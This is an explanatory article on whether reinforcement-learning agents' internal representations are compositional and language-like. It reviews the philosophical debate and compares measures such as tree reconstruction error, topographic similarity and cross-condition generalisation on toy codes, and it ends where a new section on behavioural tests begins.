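# Compositionality of internal representations in reinforcement-learning agents

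## What it would mean for an agent's representations to be compositional and language-like

Something is compositional when its meaning is determined by the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined. English sentences are mostly compositional, so anyone who knows the words and the grammar can understand a sentence they have never seen before. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades over whether human thoughts are compositional too. The same question arises for reinforcement-learning agents, computer systems that learn from rewards to do things like navigate, push boxes or follow instructions. Nobody designs the internal states that these agents develop during training. Those states may or may not consist of reusable parts combined by rules, and an agent's success at its task is not enough to show whether they do.

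### An agent, a room and a red cube

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward which action to take in each situation. For example, an agent might be in a simulated room with a few coloured objects. At each step it receives an observation, such as a small camera image, and takes one of three actions: turn left, turn right or step forward. Touching the red cube earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

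The agent's policy is the learned mapping from what it observes (and remembers) to its actions, usually expressed as probabilities. With the red cube at the left of the image, a trained agent might turn left with probability 0.9 and split the rest between the other two actions. At the start of training the probabilities are close to even and the agent wanders. When it happens to reach the cube, the training procedure changes the policy to make the actions that led there more probable. Most procedures also discount delayed rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. With γ at 0.9, a cube reached in 5 steps earns about 0.59 of the full reward and one reached in 10 steps about 0.35, so the agent comes to prefer short routes, although nothing in the procedure specifies colours, shapes or routes.

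In most current agents, the policy is a neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and uses it to compute an output. These outputs are the network's activations, which change with every observation, while the weights change only in training. Many agents also carry some activations from one step to the next as memory, which lets them keep heading for a cube that has gone out of view.

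An internal representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that later computation uses. Suppose twenty units form the same pattern whenever the red cube is on the left, and the units that choose the action respond to this pattern by favouring a left turn. The pattern then represents the cube as being on the left. If nothing later in the network used the pattern, it would be only a by-product, even if an outside observer could work out the cube's position from it.

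In a second version of the example, the agent receives an instruction with each image, such as "go to the red cube" or "go to the blue ball", and only the named object earns the reward. An agent that always seeks the red cube has little reason to represent colour and shape separately, since one pattern for "target" would be enough. Separate representations of colour and shape would be useful to an agent that follows instructions, because it meets red objects of several shapes and cubes of several colours.

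### Compositionality, systematicity and productivity

Definitions usually start from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked neural networks as models of the mind. They described a kind of system in which some representations are atomic and others are complex. The constituents of a complex representation are themselves representations, and their contents and arrangement determine the content of the whole. Fodor and Pylyshyn also required the system's operations to respond to this structure, so that the structure helps cause what the system does.

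An agent's representation RED CUBE (capitals denote representations) is compositional if one constituent stands for red, another for cube, and their combination for a thing that is both. The constituents must also keep their meaning across settings. Fodor and Pylyshyn give idioms such as "kick the bucket" as the exception to normal composition, since knowing "kick" and "bucket" doesn't help with understanding the phrase. If an agent used one pattern for the red of cubes and an unrelated pattern for the red of balls, its representations of red cubes and red balls would be like idioms, because they would share no constituent for red.

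A system is systematic if its ability to represent some combinations of parts comes with the ability to represent related ones. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might well be able to say only one of these, because one can learn any page without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the point to animals. If animal minds were not systematic, it would be common to find animals that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They were "prepared to bet" against this, while granting that the matter is empirical. An agent would lack systematicity in the same way if it could represent the cube as left of the ball but not the ball as left of the cube.

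Productivity is the ability to form indefinitely many new representations from a finite stock of parts. For example, "go to the cube next to the ball" can be extended to "go to the cube next to the ball next to the door", and so on indefinitely. Real agents and people have limited memory and time, so calling them productive is a claim about what their machinery would allow with more of both. Some neural-network researchers rejected this idealisation, pointing out that people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which is also recursive because each animal introduces a further clause about the next. They then declared the status of productivity moot and based their argument on systematicity, which doesn't require assuming infinite capacity.

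### The inference to a language of thought

The language of thought hypothesis is that thinking operates on sentence-like mental representations with parts and syntax. William of Ockham worked out a version in the fourteenth century, and Fodor revived the idea in a 1975 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* reduces it to two commitments, that thinking is a causal sequence of events in which mental representations occur and that those representations have a compositional semantics. Most defenders add logical structure, with mental counterparts of "and", "not", "if" and "all". The mental language is not a spoken language such as English, and thinkers do not hear or interpret it.

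Fodor argued for this conclusion from the observation that thought, like speech, is systematic. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If each thought were an unstructured whole, being able to think one would no more imply being able to think the other than understanding "rabbit" implies understanding "tree". If both thoughts contain the same parts in different positions, someone who can form one can form the other. A similar argument applies to inference. A thinker who can conclude P from "P and Q and R" can also conclude P from "P and Q", as one would expect if a single operation detaches a member from any conjunction. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that mental representations have parts and that there is a language of thought.

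The argument concerns the representation itself, not what it represents. The content "red cube" is complex because it combines a colour and a shape, but the pattern of activations with that content need not be complex. For example, a single unit could respond only to red cubes.

The inference is an argument to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several challenges to it. Some philosophers doubt that human thought is as systematic as Fodor supposed. Others suggest that evolution made it systematic because animals need to keep track of objects whose properties and relations keep changing, an explanation that doesn't require structured representations. For an agent, training could play the role of evolution. If an agent is rewarded equally for reaching the cube left of the ball and the ball left of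 the cube, it will acquire both abilities whatever form its representations take. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that much of the evidence for systematic human thought comes from language and introspection, which are unavailable for infants and animals. They are unavailable for most agents as well.

### Six properties of a language-like format

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, later defenders of the hypothesis, say more exactly what "language-like" means in *The Best Game in Town*. They hold that any format worth calling a language of thought must be compositional, but that this is not enough, because maps are compositional too. They list six further properties. A format may lack some of these and still qualify, and they treat the properties as scales on which a format can be more or less language-like.

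A language-like representation has discrete constituents, so one part can be removed without changing the others. Deleting "square" from "that is a pink square object" leaves the other words intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape, so neither can be removed without the other. If the agent's representation RED CUBE has discrete constituents, removing RED should leave CUBE, and the agent should then accept a cube of any colour.

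Role-filler independence requires more than discrete constituents. "John" is the same word whether John loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it. Suppose an agent receives the instruction "push the cube to the ball", then "push the ball to the cube". Its representations of the two instructions should share the constituent CUBE and the role of thing-to-push. An unordered set containing CUBE and BALL would have discrete constituents but would not record which object to push.

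A system with predicate-argument structure applies a predicate to an argument and gets something true or false. The agent would need one representation that picks out an object, such as the one in the corner, and another for being red that it could apply to that object or any other. Evidence that the agent registers "the corner object is red" would not be enough to show this structure, because, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point out, even a very simple network can express a whole proposition with one unstructured node.

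Logical operators are symbols such as NOT, AND, OR and IF, which function the same way whatever they apply to. An agent with a NOT operator would use the same constituent for "go to something that is not red" and "go to something that is not a cube". But an agent can easily behave as if it had this operator when it doesn't. In a room where everything is red or blue, it could learn to treat "not red" as meaning "blue". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a related problem for studies of animals and people, where a mental picture of a park without rabbits can take the place of the thought that there is no rabbit in the park.

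A representation is inferentially promiscuous if it is automatically available for reasoning, without help from a spoken language. Suppose a red cube is in one of two boxes. An agent looks in the left box, finds it empty, and goes to the right one. It may have reasoned that the cube is in one of the two boxes and not in the left, so it must be in the right. Or it may have learned to turn away from empty boxes. The first explanation is more credible if the agent also uses the same representation of the cube's location in other reasoning, such as planning a route around an obstacle.

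The remaining property is abstract content. A symbol can stand for a category without including particular details, as the word "bottle" does for shape and colour. An image of a cube, by contrast, always has some size and viewing angle. For the agent's CUBE representation to be abstract, it would have to be the same whatever the cube's size, distance or colour.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that these properties cluster, so that finding one raises the probability of the others. They argue that each property extends the power of abstract, general-purpose thinking, which makes it advantageous for them to evolve together. This argument barely applies to an agent that has only had to reach coloured objects in one room. If researchers find discrete constituents in such an agent, they still have to look for negation separately.

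### The 1988 dilemma and the connectionist reply

In arguing against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two small machines. One writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "A&B" appears it writes "A", which is part of the expression "A&B". The other is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The "A&B" node has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label, and the network would run the same way under different labels. Similarly, a unit that a researcher has labelled "red cube" in a diagram of an agent may have no parts that stand for "red" and "cube".

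Without structure, a set of active features can fail to specify which properties belong to the same object. Suppose an agent represents the contents of a room by switching on RED, CUBE, BLUE and BALL. The same four features are on whether the room holds a red cube and a blue ball or a blue cube and a red ball. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this objection using an example about lovers and haters. A separate feature for each combination would remove the ambiguity, but the number of features then grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 features if colour and shape are separate, 100 if each pairing has its own feature, and 10,000 if each ordered pair of coloured shapes does. The combined features also share no parts, so this scheme doesn't explain why an agent that has one should have another.

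Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, present the resulting argument as a dilemma. If a network has no compositional structure, it should fail to match the systematic and productive behaviour of people. If it succeeds, it has merely implemented a symbolic system and offers no rival account of the mind. Proponents of the argument accept that a network can be systematic, but object that being a network does not explain why it is. One can build a network that represents both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but one can just as well build a network that represents only one of them.

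Two of the replies that Russin and colleagues report address the argument's logic. David Chalmers observed that the argument proves too much, because it rests on basic features of networks that remain when a network implements a symbolic system. If it worked, it would show that such an implementation is not systematic either. Robert Hadley objected to the demand that systematicity follow from the architecture by necessity, since a programmer can make a symbolic machine unsystematic too. These replies have some merit, and the demand matters less for trained agents in any case, because a particular agent is one network with one training history, and experiments can test whether that network is systematic.

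The reply most relevant to agents is van Gelder's (1989) *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, which distinguished two ways to build a complex representation. In a concatenative scheme, the whole contains a token of each part, as "P&Q" contains "P". In a merely functional scheme it need not, provided there are general and reliable procedures for making the whole from the parts and for recovering the parts. Van Gelder's slogan was that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". His example was Gödel numbering, which codes logical formulas as numbers. If the negation sign is 3 and the sentence P is 5, "Not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers the 3 and the 5 as exponents, though neither numeral occurs in "1944".

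Activations are well suited to functional compositionality. Suppose an agent has two units, codes RED as (2, 1), BLUE as (0, 1), CUBE as (1, 3) and BALL as (1, 0), and combines colour and shape by addition. A red cube is then (3, 4), a red ball (3, 1), a blue cube (1, 4) and a blue ball (1, 1). These are all distinct, so anyone who knows the code can recover the colour and shape, even though RED's own pair, (2, 1), appears in none of them. But if the agent also adds the vectors for two objects together, a red cube with a blue ball gives (4, 5), and so does a blue cube with a red ball. The sum no longer shows which colour went with which shape. A code that preserves this information has role-filler binding. Connectionists of the time proposed several such codes, including Paul Smolensky's, which uses a tensor product to multiply the vector for each item by the vector for its role.

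Researchers disagreed about whether such codes escape the dilemma. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin granted that they have constituents "in an extended sense" but denied that they could explain systematic inference, because a part that is not present cannot cause anything. Chalmers, and separately Niklasson and van Gelder, answered that a network can compute with the structure without first unpacking it. Murat Aydede argued that these codes have real constituents, and that a network sensitive to them may be another way to realise a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, by contrast, argue that tensor products fail to preserve the identity of the original elements and so give up role-filler independence. Van Gelder conceded in 1989 that connectionists had "scarcely begun" to devise the processes their case required, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) still found it unclear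 whether existing models met the challenge.

An observer who can recover "red" and "cube" from an agent's activations has established at most half of what van Gelder asked for. There must also be a general way of combining the parts into the whole, and if this structure is to explain behaviour, the rest of the network must respond to it.

### Four claims to keep apart

Reports of compositionality in agents may make any of four claims:

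- The task is compositional: its goals or instructions combine a small stock of elements.
- The behaviour generalises compositionally: the agent succeeds on combinations of familiar elements that were absent from training.
- The internal representation is compositional: the contents of its parts and the way they combine determine its content.
- The representation is language-like: it has all or most of the six properties above.

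Four colours and four shapes give sixteen instructions of the form "go to the red cube". The task is compositional by construction, but an agent trained on all sixteen could score perfectly with the equivalent of a table containing one row per instruction. Its scores would not show how it handles a new instruction. If "red cube" is held out of training, the table has no row for it. In an example that Russin and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Gareth Evans made the same point with a toy language of ten names and ten predicates. A speaker could master its hundred sentences by knowing twenty words and a rule for combining them, or by learning each sentence separately. Evans proposed to distinguish the two cases by adding a new name. A speaker who knows the rule should be able to learn one sentence containing that name and then understand the other nine.

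Success on the held-out instruction still does not establish that the representation has the expected parts. The test may have been too easy. If the room contains a red cube and three blue objects, an agent that registers only "red" will pass. A harder case is an agent that receives its goal as a picture, compares the picture with the view ahead region by region, and walks towards the best match. It could reach every coloured shape, including ones absent from training, but it would have no constituent for red or for cube, because the same patch of the picture carries both.

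Failure is just as hard to interpret, because an agent can have compositional representations without behaving compositionally. It might form separate RED and CUBE patterns and combine them correctly, but still walk into a wall because the layers that choose its actions have never received those two patterns together.

A representation can be compositional without being language-like, as a map is. Suppose the agent keeps an internal map of the room with a marker for each object. The map is compositional because its content depends on what the markers stand for and where they are. But moving the cube's marker changes the cube's relation to everything else on the map at once, whereas a sentence can state that the cube is left of the ball without mentioning the door. A single arrangement of markers also can't express the negation of a map, or "the cube is here or there". Philosophers disagree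 about whether maps contain predicates, and where the line between maps and sentences falls depends on the answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also allows for mixed cases, in which a system applies logical operators to whole maps. An agent that joined two maps of the room with an OR would have a logical operator without predicate-argument structure.

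## How compositional structure is defined and measured

To test whether an agent's representations are compositional, researchers need a definition that assigns a number to a set of activation patterns. Several measures come from work on codes that agents invent to communicate, and one comes from recordings of monkeys' brains. For most of them, the experimenter chooses some situations, lists the parts of each one (red and cube, for example) and records the pattern that the network produces in each. The measure then shows how closely the patterns follow from the parts. But the measures differ in what they count as following from the parts, so a code can score well on one and badly on another.

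### Two codes for four objects

Suppose an agent has two units whose activations depend on which object is in view. The table gives two possible codes.

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| red cube | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| red ball | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| blue cube | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| blue ball | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Code B is code A with the patterns for the two blue objects swapped. Both codes give every object its own pattern, so neither loses information. In both, the first unit shows the colour. In code A, the second unit shows the shape, with 1 for a cube and −1 for a ball. In code B, a 1 on the second unit means a cube if the object is red and a ball if it is blue.

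Researchers often look for a variable with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read it from activations. A nonlinear probe reads shape perfectly from both codes. For code B, it can multiply the two activations, which gives 1 for both cubes and −1 for both balls. A nonlinear probe would succeed on any code with four distinct patterns, so its success does not show how the code is organised. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations and compare the total with a threshold. It can read shape from code A but not from code B, where the cubes sit at opposite corners of a square and no straight line separates them from the balls.

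### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed searching for the parts that best explain the patterns and then measuring how much they leave unexplained. His starting point is a strict definition. A code f is compositional if there is an operation * such that

f(x) = f(a) * f(b)

whenever the input x consists of the parts a and b. Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so tree reconstruction error (TRE) measures how far a code is from meeting it. The procedure has four steps:

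1. Write each input as a tree of basic parts. A red cube is ⟨red, cube⟩, and a scene with two objects might be ⟨⟨red, cube⟩, ⟨blue, ball⟩⟩.
2. Choose a composition function * and a distance δ between patterns.
3. Give each basic part a vector and combine the vectors along each tree to get a predicted pattern, f̂(x). Adjust the vectors until the total distance between predicted and actual patterns is as small as possible.
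4. Average the distances that remain over the n inputs: TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(x), f̂(x)).

With addition as the composition function and squared distance as δ, the vectors red = (1, 0), blue = (−1, 0), cube = (0, 1) and ball = (0, −1) reproduce all four patterns of code A, so the error is 0. For code B, the same colour vectors account for the first unit. The second unit is 1 for the red cube and the blue ball and −1 for the other two objects, so it averages 0 for each colour and each shape. The best additive prediction for the second unit is therefore 0 for every object. Each prediction is off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1.

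Code B's error falls to 0 under a different composition function. Let colour be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let shape be 1 for cube and −1 for ball. The function (colour, colour × shape) then reproduces code B exactly. More generally, Andreas proved that if every input has its own tree, some composition function achieves an error of 0, because the function could be a table that lists the right pattern for each input. Researchers therefore have to choose a restricted kind of function beforehand, and the error they report is relative to that choice.

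Andreas checked the measure against human judgement, using vectors for English words and two-word phrases learned from about 250 million words of text. People had rated how far the meaning of each phrase follows from its words, from 0 for phrases like "gravy train" to 5 for ones like "graduate student". With addition as the composition function, phrases with a higher error tended to have lower ratings, as expected, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Polo shirt" and "research project" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest.

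A code that expresses almost nothing can also have a low error. If an agent produced the same pattern for every object, assigning that pattern to both colours and a zero vector to both shapes would give an error of 0. When Andreas trained pairs of agents to communicate, low error accompanied poor communication more often than good, largely because some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw. An image classifier he trained also had a low error at the start of training, when its representations barely distinguished the inputs. A low error is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the patterns differ. The error also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in code B would raise its squared error from 1 to 4 without changing its structure. Andreas avoided this problem in two of his experiments by using cosine distance, which depends only on the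 directions of the vectors.

### Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity is the correlation between distances among meanings and distances among the messages that express them. It doesn't require a composition function. The idea comes from *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (Brighton and Kirby, 2006), which simulated languages passing from one generation of learners to the next and treated meanings and signals as points in two spaces. In a compositional language, neighbouring meanings tend to have neighbouring signals, as "large olive pike" and "large olive tench" do, whereas in a language without compositional structure their signals are scattered at random. The strength of this tendency can vary.

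To compute the score, a researcher measures two distances for every pair of inputs, one between their meanings and one between their messages or patterns. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances, with a maximum of 1. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) followed the usual practice for invented codes. They based the distance between meanings on how many attribute values two inputs share, and used edit distance for messages, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other. They then correlated the ranks of the distances (Spearman correlation).

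The four objects form six pairs. Four pairs differ in one attribute and two differ in both. In code A, the pairs that differ in one attribute are 2 units apart and the pairs that differ in both are about 2.83 apart, so the correlation is 1. In code B, the correlation is −0.5. For example, the red cube and blue ball differ in both attributes but are only 2 apart, while the red cube and blue cube differ only in colour but are about 2.83 apart.

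Very different kinds of structure can have the same topographic similarity. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that a code which joins symbols in a fixed order can score the same as one which mixes insertions and deletions in no particular order. Andreas proved a limited connection between topographic similarity and tree reconstruction error. If no input has an error above ε, and the distance function meets certain conditions, then the distance between two patterns is at most the distance between their trees plus 2ε. This is only an upper limit, so different trees can still share a pattern, as "2 + 3" and "1 + 4" do in a code that represents sums by their results.

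The score also depends on a sensible measure of distance between meanings, which is harder to find for photographs than for lists of attributes. *Emergent Communication* (2022) reports experiments in which agents exchanged messages about images. Changes to training that improved the agents' handling of new images did not produce matching gains in topographic similarity. Using labelled attributes to measure the distance between photographs of faces did not reveal a trend either.

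### Positional disentanglement

Chaabouni and colleagues wanted measures that reward a particular form of composition. Positional disentanglement is high when each position in a message carries information about one attribute and no other, as in "red triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second the shape. The calculation uses mutual information, I(s; a), the amount by which knowing symbol s reduces uncertainty about attribute a. For each position j in a message of length L, the researcher finds the attribute a₁ that the symbol sⱼ is most informative about and the runner-up, a₂. The score is

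posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

where H(sⱼ) is the entropy of the position, a measure of how much its symbols vary. Positions that never vary don't count.

Writing each activation as plus or minus turns the two codes into two-symbol messages. In code A, the first symbol carries one bit about colour and none about shape, and the second does the reverse. Each position has an entropy of one bit, so each scores 1, and the code's average score is 1. In code B, the first position still scores 1, but the second carries no information about colour alone or shape alone, so it scores 0 and the average is 0.5.

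Chaabouni and colleagues introduced bag-of-symbols disentanglement for languages in which symbol order doesn't affect meaning, as in the English phrase "cats and dogs". It replaces the symbol at each position with the number of times each symbol occurs in the message. This reverses the ranking of the two codes. In code B, a cube always has two plus signs or none and a ball always has one, so the counts determine the shape but only partly determine the colour, and the score is 1/3. Code A scores 0 because the counts are equally informative about colour and shape.

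Chaabouni and colleagues also built three small languages to show how the measures diverge. Each language uses three-symbol messages to express two attributes, each with four possible values.

| Language | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

Language 1 is perfectly regular, but its topographic similarity is lower because it uses two symbols for the first attribute and one for the second. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, states that positional disentanglement assumes messages have exactly as many symbols as there are attributes. This is too strict, since Language 1 has three symbols for two attributes and still has a positional disentanglement of 1. Languages 2 and 3 have the same topographic similarity but quite different structures.

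The measures correlate only weakly on codes that agents develop themselves. Across all successful training runs, Chaabouni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, 0.38 between topographic similarity and the bag-of-symbols measure, and 0.31 between the two disentanglement measures. Topographic similarity and the bag-of-symbols measure also fell as the number of possible messages grew, although a good measure of structure shouldn't depend much on that number.

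Positional disentanglement is less suitable for activations than for messages, because there is no reason for each unit in a network to encode its own attribute. Rotating code A by 45 degrees moves the red cube to (0, 1.41), the red ball to (1.41, 0), the blue cube to (−1.41, 0) and the blue ball to (0, −1.41). Each unit now carries half a bit about colour and half a bit about shape, so positional disentanglement drops from 1 to 0. The additive error is still 0 and topographic similarity is still 1, because rotation preserves sums and distances.

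### Cross-condition generalisation

Rotation doesn't affect a linear probe either, since the probe can adjust its weights. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used linear probes in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded 1,378 neurons from two monkeys performing a task that switched between two contexts without warning. Context, expected reward and correct action combined to give eight conditions. They trained a probe on some conditions and tested it on the rest, whereas an ordinary decoding test trains and tests on different trials from the same conditions. Their measure, cross-condition generalisation, is the probe's accuracy on the held-out conditions, averaged over the possible ways of dividing the conditions. They call a variable abstract if this accuracy is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions placed at random in the space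 of activations.

A linear shape probe trained on the two red items learns to classify an item as a cube when the second unit is positive. Its accuracy on the blue items is 100% in code A and 0% in code B. The full average also includes less natural splits, such as training on the red cube and blue ball. In code A, the other two objects then lie exactly on the probe's boundary, so its accuracy is at chance. Over all four ways of choosing one cube and one ball for training, the average accuracy is 75% in code A and 0% in code B.

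In Bernardi and colleagues' experiments, cross-condition generalisation gave very different results from ordinary decoding. After a picture appeared, a probe could read the context from the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation was at chance. They also trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear probe could read all 35 from the network's last hidden layer. Only the two divisions that the network had been trained to report generalised across conditions, so an experimenter using only an ordinary probe could have attributed to the network 33 variables that its task did not require.

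The same group trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. In a considerable fraction of training runs, context became abstract in the agent's last layer, even though neither the inputs nor the outputs explicitly represented it. Training can also change the geometry in animals. According to *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, by the end of learning, a probe trained to read the context from responses to blue and green stimuli could also read it from responses to pink and khaki ones.

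A code can have reusable parts and still show low cross-condition generalisation. Suppose code B gains a third unit that is 1 for cubes and −1 for balls. A probe trained on all four objects can read shape perfectly from this unit. For red objects, the second and third units predict shape equally well, so a probe trained only on red objects uses both and cannot learn to ignore the second. On blue objects the two units cancel out, and the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

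The measure can also give a different result from tree reconstruction error. For example, a code with the red cube at (1, 4), the red ball at (1, 2), the blue cube at (−1, −2) and the blue ball at (−1, −4) is perfectly additive. But a shape probe trained on the red items puts its boundary at 3 on the second unit. Both blue items fall below that, so the probe classifies both as balls and scores 50%. Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score is useful in cases like this. It is the cosine of the angle between the ball-to-cube direction among red objects and the same direction among blue ones. If the objects can be paired in several ways, the score is the highest value. It is 1 here and in code A, and −1 in code B. The score is quick to calculate but ignores noise, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a probe will generalise.

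High cross-condition generalisation for a single variable is weak evidence of compositionality. An agent that represented colour and ignored shape would score perfectly for colour but have nothing to combine it with, so researchers need to test every variable. The held-out conditions are also new only to the probe. Bernardi and colleagues tested monkeys that had met all eight conditions many times, and they say they are assuming that the result is a good guide to genuinely new situations.

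Code A's structure also limits the agent. Suppose it must approach red cubes and blue balls and avoid the other two objects. The two objects in each pair are at opposite corners of the square, so no weighted sum of the two units can separate the pairs. Bernardi and colleagues found that the monkeys' neurons avoided much of this limitation. Context and reward were abstract in all three brain areas shortly before a new picture appeared, but a linear probe could also read almost every other division of the conditions, more than a perfectly factorised code would allow. A code can combine abstraction with this flexibility if its square is bent slightly out of its plane. Researchers should therefore not expect a capable agent to have an exactly additive code.

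### Binding colours to shapes

Adding the patterns of two objects loses the information about which colour belongs to which shape. In code A, for example, a red cube and a blue ball give (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0), and a blue cube and a red ball give (−1, 1) + (1, −1) = (0, 0). Tree reconstruction error does not detect this loss. With addition as the composition function, the code for scenes has an error of 0 because each scene's pattern is exactly the sum of its parts.

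Andreas faced this problem when he trained agents to describe pairs of objects. He replaced addition with Aθ + Bθ′, where θ and θ′ are the codes of the first and second parts. The matrices A and B are learned during fitting and can move the symbols of the two parts to different places in the message, so a symbol's position helps show which object it belongs to.

Smolensky's tensor product, introduced in a 1990 paper, is a more general way to bind fillers to roles. In this example the roles are "colour of the cube" and "colour of the ball", and the fillers are red and blue. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let the cube role be (1, 0) and the ball role (0, 1). Binding a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the colour vector by each number in the role vector and arranging the products in a matrix, with a row for each colour number and a column for each role number. The sum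 of the two objects' matrices represents the scene. In the table, semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

| Scene | Cube | Ball | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube and blue ball | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] |
| blue cube and red ball | [0 0; 1 0] | [0 1; 0 0] | [0 1; 1 0] |

The two sums differ, and the colours can be recovered from them. Multiplying a scene's matrix by the cube role (1, 0) gives the first column, which is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second. This works in general only if no filler vector is a linear combination of the other fillers and no role vector is a linear combination of the other roles. Code A fails this condition because blue is the negative of red and ball is the negative of cube. The two minus signs cancel, so a red cube and a blue ball receive the same matrix.

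Tensor products are large. Ten independent colour vectors and ten independent role vectors need a matrix of 100 numbers, and each further level of structure multiplies the size again. A scheme with a separate feature for every pairing needs just as many numbers, but the tensor product uses one rule for all pairings, so it already has a code for a new combination of a familiar colour and shape. Researchers can use the tensor product as the composition function in tree reconstruction error, and some have fitted tensor products to the activations of language models.

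### Measuring without naming the parts

All the measures so far require the experimenter to name the parts in advance, and the wrong choice can hide real structure. Suppose the agent with code B earns a reward for reaching red cubes and blue balls. Its second unit is then 1 for objects that earn a reward and −1 for the rest. The additive error is 1 if the parts are colour and shape, but 0 if they are colour and reward. An experimenter who tested only colour and shape would wrongly conclude that the code was not additive.

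Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, define the parts as whatever gives the shortest description of the representation. They use Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. Let Z be the full set of activation patterns that a researcher has recorded. They assume that for a compositional representation, the shortest program for Z has a particular form. It assigns each pattern a "sentence", a string of discrete symbols, and then applies a function f that turns sentences into patterns. Finally it corrects whatever errors remain. With W for the sentences and p for their probability distribution, the total length is

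K(Z) = K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)

where the bar means "given". The compositionality of the representation is the ratio

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

and the denominator is the length of f plus the length of the corrections. The score is high if the patterns as a whole are complex but a simple function can produce them from their sentences. These sentences are not in English or any other human language. They are simply the symbols that compress the patterns best.

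An arbitrary code scores low, because f has to be a table with an entry for every sentence. With a vocabulary of 10 symbols and sentences of 4 symbols, the table has 10,000 entries. If each symbol has its own vector and f joins the vectors, f needs only 10 vectors and a short rule. An agent that produces the same pattern for everything also scores low, because K(Z) is tiny, even though its tree reconstruction error is 0.

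Because f can take any form, code B is no longer at a clear disadvantage. Its rule, (colour, colour × shape), is only slightly longer than addition. With just four objects, the definition can hardly distinguish the two codes from each other or from a table, since a program that lists four patterns is about as short as any rule. A rule becomes noticeably shorter than a list only when there are many more combinations.

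Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition on artificial representations generated with known programs, so they knew the length of each component. The score fell as they made the meaning of each symbol depend on more of its neighbours and as they added rules to a grammar. It rose when they used longer sentences to describe patterns of a fixed size. Topographic similarity fell in that last case, and it was highest for a vocabulary of one symbol, which can't express any distinctions. These tests show that the definition matches their intuitions about cases they constructed, but not that anyone can find the parts of an unfamiliar network.

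That is much harder, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A researcher would have to search every combination of sentences, distribution and function, and could at best find a short description without knowing whether it is the shortest. Elmoznino and colleagues outline a method that would train a network to compress patterns into discrete symbols, but they didn't apply it to real representations, and they warn that the results might depend on the network's design. The definition also covers only discrete parts. A smooth representation, such as an agent's running estimate of its position in a room, would score low because symbols can only approximate it.

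Elmoznino and colleagues estimated a simpler version of the measure on real data, in which the researcher supplies the sentences. Suppose the patterns stand for 16 equally likely objects. Each takes 4 bits to specify, so a list of 16 takes 64 bits. If the supplied sentences are arbitrary names, knowing them doesn't shorten the list, and the ratio is 64/64 = 1. If a 16-bit rule could recover every object from its sentence, the ratio would be 64/16 = 4. To estimate the denominator, which is the number of bits needed once the sentences are known, Elmoznino and colleagues trained a network to predict each item from its sentence after seeing the earlier ones, and added up the bits needed to correct its predictions. A simple rule takes few examples to learn, so the total stays small. This version works with ordinary machine-learning tools, but the researcher again has to choose the parts.

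## Behavioural tests on combinations the agent never met in training

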